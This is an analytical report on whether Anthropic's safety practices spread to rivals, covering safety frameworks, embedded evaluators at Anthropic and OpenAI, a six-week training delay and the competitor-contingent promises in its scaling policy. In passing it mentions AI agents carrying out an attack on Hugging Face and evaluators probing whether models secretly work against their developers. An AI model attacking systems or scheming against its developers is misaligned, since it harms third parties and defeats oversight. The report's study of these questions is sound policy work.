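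A carmaker could do well in the test without making drivers any safer on the road. The institute's paper *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* examined this by comparing death rates for drivers of cars with different ratings. The rate was the number of drivers who died in frontal crashes divided by the number involved in crashes that the police recorded, adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, and drivers of cars rated acceptable, the second-best grade, were 11% less likely. Drivers of cars rated marginal were 5% less likely to die than those in cars rated poor, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

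These results suggest that the ratings saved lives, but carmakers who strengthened a car's structure may have improved other things at the same time. The institute was also judging its own test.

The best evidence that public notice mattered is how carmakers treated the passenger side. At first IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver. Some makers then strengthened only that side, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. They knew how to protect the passenger, having just protected the driver of the same car, but nobody was publishing a score for the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. The institute added a passenger-side test, and from the 2018 model year it required a good or acceptable rating in it for its highest award.

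Carmakers faced pressure from more than ratings. According to IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, government mandates and voluntary commitments also affected how quickly improvements spread.

AI differs from cars in ways that mostly weaken the effect of a rating. The buyer of a safe car is usually one of the people it protects, so a good rating appeals to the buyer's self-interest, which a good score for an AI model often does not. People who attack a model's safeguards also change their methods, while a crash barrier behaves the same way every year. Finally, the institute could check its ratings against a large number of real deaths, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to show whether the tests measure the right thing.

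Access is another difficulty. A crash-test laboratory can buy any car on sale, but an outside tester cannot buy an AI model that its developer uses internally and has not released. Some of the most worrying models are of this kind, including those behind the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators are one proposed remedy.

Customers can also change an AI model after the sale, whereas few car owners rebuild the front of the car. Mistral scored last in the Future of Life Institute's index and complained to Axios that the approach penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral releases its models' weights, and it says the businesses that use them can build in whatever safety controls they need. A customer could equally remove controls, so a rating of the original model would be a poor guide to the safety of the version in use.

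### The cost of staying in front

Amodei's strategy requires Anthropic to have something that recruits and customers want. Few ambitious researchers would choose a careful company with poor models over a leading laboratory. A safety-minded developer therefore has to keep its models at least nearly as capable as the best. Each advance gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and if they do, everyone has less time to make the next generation safe.

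Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to raise its competitors' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", which he calls "a real tension". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff, but concedes that the company has made many mistakes.

Whether he is right depends on quantities that are very hard to measure. Suppose that without a safety-minded company at the front, dangerous systems would arrive in 36 months, and the industry would employ 100 safety researchers until then, for a total of 3,600 researcher-months of work. With such a company at the front, its rivals hire more safety researchers, and the industry's total rises to 150. The industry then does more safety work as long as the systems take more than 24 months to arrive. If they arrive in 30 months, it does 900 researcher-months more than it would have without the company, and if they arrive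 in 20, it does 600 less.

The assumptions behind this calculation favour the strategy. Some research takes time no matter how many people work on it, and the practices that rivals copy may not be good enough. Mowshowitz, who makes the second point, argues that Anthropic is inducing others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as well as towards better safety. He considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gains in safety do not justify the race to superintelligence.

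It matters a lot how close to the lead a careful company must be for its competitors to follow. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. He had sounded firmer in an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he called the forces behind it "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Calvin had complained, among other things, about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the comment better. A developer can be at the frontier without being first. If a close second has nearly as much influence as the leader, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and lose little of its power to set an example.

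The objection reached a much wider audience on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories write that Anthropic warns such AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week and that the offering raised over $81 billion, the largest ever.

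Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, writes that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. They include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin also reports that CAIS, alongside the statement, accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

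A company that stopped alone might fall behind without reducing the overall risk by much, which gives it a reason to loosen its promises. But the Center for AI Safety had already warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that looser commitments speed up development, which in turn encourages more loosening.

The number and variety of signatures show how widespread the distrust is, but not whether Anthropic speeds up the field more than it improves it, and the statement offers no estimate. Some of those involved have ties to xAI, a competitor. Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, advises xAI, and the signatory Igor Babuschkin co-founded it. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because, in their view, it alone presents itself as an AI safety company.

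Distrust of this kind could directly weaken the race to the top. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) portrays Anthropic as losing allies who helped make it. If the job candidates who care most about safety stop preferring Anthropic, fewer of them will tell its rivals that they chose Anthropic for its practices.

Amodei's reply to Calvin predates the statement but addresses several of the same charges. He listed decisions that he says cost Anthropic a lot, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Amodei defended the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility.

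Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's Senate Bill 53 than the one that passed. But Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

In his November essay, published twelve days after the statement, Amodei defended the strategy again. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he now believes that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present period safely, and Anthropic's own delay is a modest step in that direction.

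Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, would ask for more than a slower pace. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he insists that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

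In September, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, and in November he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. These requests suggest he is not confident that the race to the top, with its pressure from recruits, customers and journalists, will bring every rival into line.

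## How closely rivals matched three practices that Anthropic began

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. In September 2026 it promised outside evaluators much the same access as an employee, and on 30 November it announced the six-week delay to its next large training run. By 5 December 2026, its rivals had had more than three years to respond to the framework, twelve weeks to the promise and five days to the delay.

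### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks published as of December 2025, including these three. The other nine came from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Eight of the twenty companies that made the promise were not on the list.

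The eleven companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic were not necessarily imitating it. Anthropic was itself carrying out an idea that METR, an evaluator, had introduced earlier in 2023, before any company had a framework. METR could have led several companies to write frameworks by promoting the idea to them, even if the companies had paid no attention to each other.

In the autumn of 2023 the British government also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. The Seoul promise came with a deadline, the next summit in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks that month. Two companies followed Anthropic in the eight months between its framework and the Seoul summit, and nine did in the nineteen months after the summit. The deadline seems to have led more companies to publish than Anthropic's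 example alone did.

The example may still have mattered. Three companies had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, so officials could ask for something that already existed, and no company could call it impossible. If that is what happened, Anthropic influenced its rivals more through governments than through the recruits and customers whom Amodei credits.

The wording of the frameworks is some evidence of copying. Anthropic's threshold for weapons risk concerned a model that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's concerned help for "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Magic's refers to a non-expert and Microsoft's to someone with a scientific or technical education. These companies may have read each other's documents, or they may have consulted the same biosecurity experts. Cohere's framework instead deals with malware, child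 sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and it sets no threshold for biological weapons. Cohere apparently adopted the idea of having a framework but not Anthropic's view of its purpose.

The count of twelve is probably the last to reflect mostly voluntary decisions. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so a longer list today would partly reflect compliance with the law.

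### How much of the substance spread

All twelve companies promise safeguards for the models they release, some form of accountability and updates to their frameworks. Eleven promise to protect their model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine describe conditions in which they would hold back a release. Eight describe conditions in which they would stop developing a model; Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not. Seven promise to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities, because a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look harmless.

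Those counts cover only nine broad elements. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked the twelve documents for more specific commitments, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored every company on every criterion, recorded the passage and reasoning behind each score, and gave some criteria more weight in the total.

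Anthropic, which began the practice, had the most thorough document, scoring 34%. The median score was 18%, so a typical follower had adopted about half as much of what the researchers were looking for. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best performance on every criterion. Suppose company A scores 80% on one criterion and 20% on another, while company B scores 10% and 60%. With equal weights, A averages 50% and B averages 35%, but a company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would average 70%. The ceiling for the twelve real companies is 54%, three times their median score. It is also 20 points above Anthropic's score, so Anthropic could improve substantially by copying its followers where they did better.

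| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment: which mitigations the company will use | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis: how much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a measure, such as hiring outside auditors, it becomes harder for others to call that measure impractical. This is the reasoning behind a demonstrated standard. But they scored whether the documents contained commitments, not how good the commitments were, and they acknowledge that a company may not do what its document promises. A company may also have good practices that it never wrote down. The ceiling of 54% is therefore good evidence of what companies are willing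 to promise, but weaker evidence of what they can do.

The grades also depend on judgement. The criteria follow a risk-management scheme that Siméon Campos of SaferAI helped to write, and he is also one of the graders. A different scheme might have ranked the companies differently, but only a very different one would have raised the 18% score to a respectable level. The researchers say low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation.

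On some subjects, nobody had set an example. Most companies scored close to zero for plans to discover unknown risks. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, most companies described research they hoped to do, and few described working safeguards.

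Much of the language also lets companies decide later. Most say they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some companies weakened earlier promises when they revised their policies, without clearly explaining why. Anthropic's grade predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

### The promise to let evaluators in

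Amodei made the promise about evaluators on 12 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned. The evaluators were to have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). According to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), they would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. They would also report incidents and check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Amodei asked every other frontier developer to accept the same arrangement.

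Evaluators had previously worked mostly from outside, often testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. The behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, and outsiders cannot learn about these by questioning the model.

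Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" on social media the same day and said that OpenAI would follow. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) points out that the heads of these companies rarely support one another in public. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. Elon Musk also said that week that AI development needed to slow down, but agreeing with that aim does not commit xAI to letting inspectors in.

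OpenAI had its own reasons to give outside evaluators access. Its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and two outside evaluators had investigated it. OpenAI might well have expanded such work without prompting. Still, Altman accepted a rival's specific proposal the day it appeared and promised "employee-like access", the phrase Amodei had used. This is much more direct evidence of imitation than anything in the history of safety frameworks.

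After Altman's reply, Amodei repeated the request to competitors on television on 13 September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026). On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter asking all frontier companies to adopt the practice on minimum terms. Four days later, OpenAI set out its own terms, which named four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle would give a company time to fix a problem before the assessors published it.

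Then, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording is much looser than Altman's promise. A signatory could satisfy the pledge by hiring an accounting firm to inspect a few documents, without giving anyone a desk, a laptop or the freedom to talk to staff.

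### What Anthropic provided

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received workspace and company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

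METR's first major result from inside the company followed three weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

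METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. It would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. An outside tester could have tracked the scores of released models, but not the internal data behind much of this judgement.

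Readers cannot check most of that judgement either. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

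The reason may be sincere, since a report that taught rivals how to speed up could undermine safety. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular case. Such a broad right is also hard to reconcile with the promise that evaluators could publish without editorial control, although Anthropic can fairly reply that it left the conclusions alone. Still, the standard for competitors had changed by November, and they could now match Anthropic without letting evaluators publish whatever they found.

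In September, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement could not work even in principle. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit, and that METR is too small for the task.

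Gyges's most important objection is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR did publish an uncomfortable finding about Anthropic, which suggests that it does not simply take the company's side. It remains untested whether Anthropic would keep inviting METR after a much worse finding.

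### What OpenAI provided

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, just over nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, each with a defined project: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while staff were using the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

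METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI also expects it to test the company's monitoring. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

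The terms vary between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

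| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Employee-like, in Anthropic's description, with workspace, company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, data and records for each project; limited contact with staff |
| **Duration** | Permanent, according to Amodei's promise; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
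| **Independence** | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's models free of charge | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves its staff |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic may remove any non-public information; METR may disclose that it did so | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information; assessors may explain the effect on their conclusions |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its assessments, the first on 5 November | Apollo Research plans two reports; Transluce plans one, covering released models only |

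The two companies treat redaction fairly similarly. Apollo Research even has a written protection that bars OpenAI from asking it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. The companies differ more on access and on what assessors may examine in public. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish those results. The public will therefore learn least about internal models, the kind that made people want embedded evaluators.

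Contact with employees is another weak point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo Research is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Even after a permitted conversation, Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may disclose that it declined.

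This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also discourages conversations that help an investigator work out where to look. An ordinary employee would expect to be able to talk to colleagues and read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the Slack messages.

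### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired that autumn, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak may bear a grudge, but he knows what such work requires because he had been the technical contact for the two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

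OpenAI describes the programme differently. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce confirms that it intends to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

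OpenAI has a point about standards, since the forum's letter set out what evaluators wanted but no company had agreed to be judged by it. A short trial may also be a sensible way to begin when outsiders will be handling some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. But Altman did not promise a trial, and a narrow project covers only the questions that the company and the assessor thought of in advance. An embedded evaluator is supposed to notice problems that no one anticipated.

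Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's announcement presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI has probably met the accord's terms, and before the deadline. Six companies had agreed on a looser standard seventeen days after Altman accepted the stricter one, which gave OpenAI an easier standard to be judged by.

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, but their commitment to hire an external auditor by 31 December does not require them to treat that auditor like an employee. Microsoft is not among the six signatories. Altman is the only rival chief executive known to have promised what Amodei asked for, and OpenAI has so far delivered part of it.

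### The six-week delay

A delay is much harder to copy than a document, because a company that waits while its rivals work may fall behind. METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much progress a delay could lose. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice its earlier pace, losing six weeks of progress is equivalent to losing twelve weeks at the old pace. At METR's lower and higher figures, the equivalent is about eight and eighteen weeks. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while it postpones the main training run.

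The benefit to everyone else may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect of the six-week delay shortly after Amodei announced it. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later. Other companies keep training their models during the delay, and delaying one run need not set back a company's later progress by the same amount. Any direct benefit would have to come mainly from what Anthropic does with the time, or from other companies following its example.

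No rival was known to have matched the delay by 5 December, but five days is hardly long enough for a company to revise a training schedule. Anthropic may not have been first, since OpenAI delayed training in September in response to a specific failure. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision, so if Anthropic set an example, it was to delay training before something goes wrong.

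OpenAI had also said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering in November. Delaying a share sale can be expensive, though it is different from delaying a model, and OpenAI's decision makes it harder to see Anthropic simply as the leader and OpenAI as the follower.

Outsiders would struggle to recognise a matching delay anyway. A company that had always planned to start training in March could announce in December that it was waiting until March, and it would be praised even though its plans had not changed. Another company might be halfway through a training run and have nothing to postpone. Outsiders could judge such an announcement only if someone had seen the original schedule. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", and the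 need to see the schedule illustrates why. OpenAI's restrictions on its assessors may therefore also make it harder for the company to prove that it has slowed down.

### Whether costly practices spread more slowly

Fewer companies seem to have followed Anthropic when the practice was more burdensome. Eleven followed it in writing a framework, which is a small burden. One partly followed it in admitting evaluators, which is a larger burden, and none is known to have followed it yet in delaying a model, the most burdensome of the three.

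However, the least demanding practice has also had the most time to spread. Nine weeks after Anthropic published its framework, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had published one; OpenAI took about three months. By the same point after Amodei's promise, OpenAI was about to sign up four assessors. The more demanding practice therefore spread faster at first, though only in a reduced form. But companies in September 2026 were dealing with a recent attack and intense public attention, while no comparable alarm accompanied the first framework.

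Comparing the promises within each company's framework is fairer, because each company chose which ones to include in a single document. All twelve companies promised to update their policies, which commits them to almost nothing. Eight set conditions for halting development, which could require a major sacrifice. This supports the idea that companies less readily adopt promises that demand more of them.

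Money cannot be the whole explanation. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% and the other eight scored 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Amazon and Google could easily afford a risk officer, and other industries have employed them for decades. Companies may be reluctant to appoint one because a risk officer with real authority can tell the chief executive not to release a product.

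The terms for evaluators raise the same kind of concern. OpenAI would spend almost nothing to let Transluce publish results about an internal model or to give assessors access to Slack, but either could reveal something the company would prefer to keep private. Anthropic gave more access but also withheld information that might help its competitors. At both companies, evaluators got a good deal of computing power and staff time but met resistance when they wanted confidential information or independence.

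Three cases cannot establish how often rivals follow Anthropic's example. These cases are prominent partly because others adopted them or argued about them, and a practice that Anthropic introduced and everyone ignored would probably not be among them. The auditors due by 31 December will provide a better test than another announcement would. Google, Meta and xAI can each meet the accord's terms with little effort, so any of them that lets its auditor question staff freely and publish the answers will have chosen to do more than the accord requires.

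## Promises to match a competitor

A developer can publish a promise about how it will respond to its rivals. Anthropic calls such promises competitor-contingent commitments, because what they require of the company depends on what other developers do. In principle, they could help an industry that is stuck with only one careful company, because a developer that has promised to match better practice can no longer wait to see whether matching is in its interest. Anthropic made three such promises in February 2026, in the same document in which it withdrew a stricter one.

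### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The stricter promise, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop and wait if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor quoted an executive as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

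The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. At that level, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious research on security, and it wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

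The recommendation to the industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is much harder to meet. It says that every developer should make a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model's weights, and that the controls should restrain even the chief executive. The current version, 3.4, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

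Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all acted, but anyone who acts alone ends up worse off and changes little. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

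Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, for a total of about 10%. If one stops, the total falls to about 8%. If it continues instead, its research and example must cut every developer's risk by more than a fifth, to below 1.6%, to reduce the total more than stopping would. The required cut is smaller if the company was already safer than the others, because stopping then removes less risk. Anthropic does not estimate its influence on rivals in its policy, and it concedes there that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

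Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Events just before the rewrite make this incentive plausible. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic may have been correcting a bad incentive, or removing a duty that would soon have applied to it. In its favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it maintained that the model was below the threshold.

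Anthropic gave up a promise about stronger protections for more capable models. As Williams and Freund point out, it did not lower any protection already in place.

### The three promises in Appendix A

The new promises are in an appendix on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, or it expects them to, provided that automation is a plausible cause and a further speed-up seems likely.

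| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | General upleveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | A competitor has a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could implement at comparable or lower effort or cost |
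| **Evidence** | "Clear evidence" about competitors' progress | "Strong evidence" about all of these competitors | "Strong evidence" about one competitor |
| **Duty** | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic can tell | Make a "significant effort" to meet or exceed the competitor's performance |
| **Delay** | Required while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Required until Anthropic catches up on safety | Not necessarily |

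A company in the lead has time to wait, so Anthropic promises to follow its own recommendation when it is well ahead. But the promise is harder to trigger than to end. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor is close before the duty begins, and it can resume work as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. The lead also shrinks while Anthropic waits. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, considers anything above three months significant, and needs nine months to make its model safe. If its rivals keep their pace, it must wait five months and may then continue with the safety work unfinished.

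When rivals are close, Anthropic must delay only if all of them are careful. It must then match their overall protection, although the wording doesn't specify whether that means matching the most protective rival or the least. Each rival must already have a strong argument for safety, so even matching the least protective would demand a lot.

Anthropic does not have to delay when a close rival is careless, which is the case that motivated the rewrite. It also need not delay when it does not know whether a rival is close or careful, because a delay requires clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead or strong evidence that its close rivals are careful.

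General upleveling is easier to trigger because it covers models of any capability and needs evidence about only one competitor. But it requires less of Anthropic, which sets no deadline for its "significant effort" and would keep its promise even if it tried seriously and failed.

The cost condition also has odd results, because it compares one company's cost with another's. A safeguard that cost a rival $200 million qualifies if Anthropic would also have to spend about $200 million. A safeguard that cost a rival $1 million, because the rival already owned the necessary software, might not qualify if Anthropic had to spend $5 million, even though Anthropic could easily afford it. If a rival made such a promise, the safeguards most likely to trigger it would be those with a published design and a low running cost, like the later Constitutional Classifiers.

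### Do the promises already apply?

Anthropic may be close to the point where the two promises about highly capable models matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a regulatory filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

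In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already called it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier, with the models of 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

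The definition also changed that month. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the threshold is not met if AI has greatly sped up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement. The change also affects when Anthropic must delay under its promises about competitors, because those promises depend on the same definition.

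Anthropic meets half of the condition for being in the lead if it expects a highly capable model imminently, but its filing gives no date for one. It would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic sees the race, but it does not suggest that Anthropic is confident of a long lead.

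Appendix A does not limit what Anthropic may do voluntarily. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 30 November it used that freedom to delay its next large training run, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei describes such steps as voluntary and unilateral. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The appendix is evidently a poor guide to what the company will choose to do, but a company can reverse a voluntary step whenever it likes.

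### Hard cases

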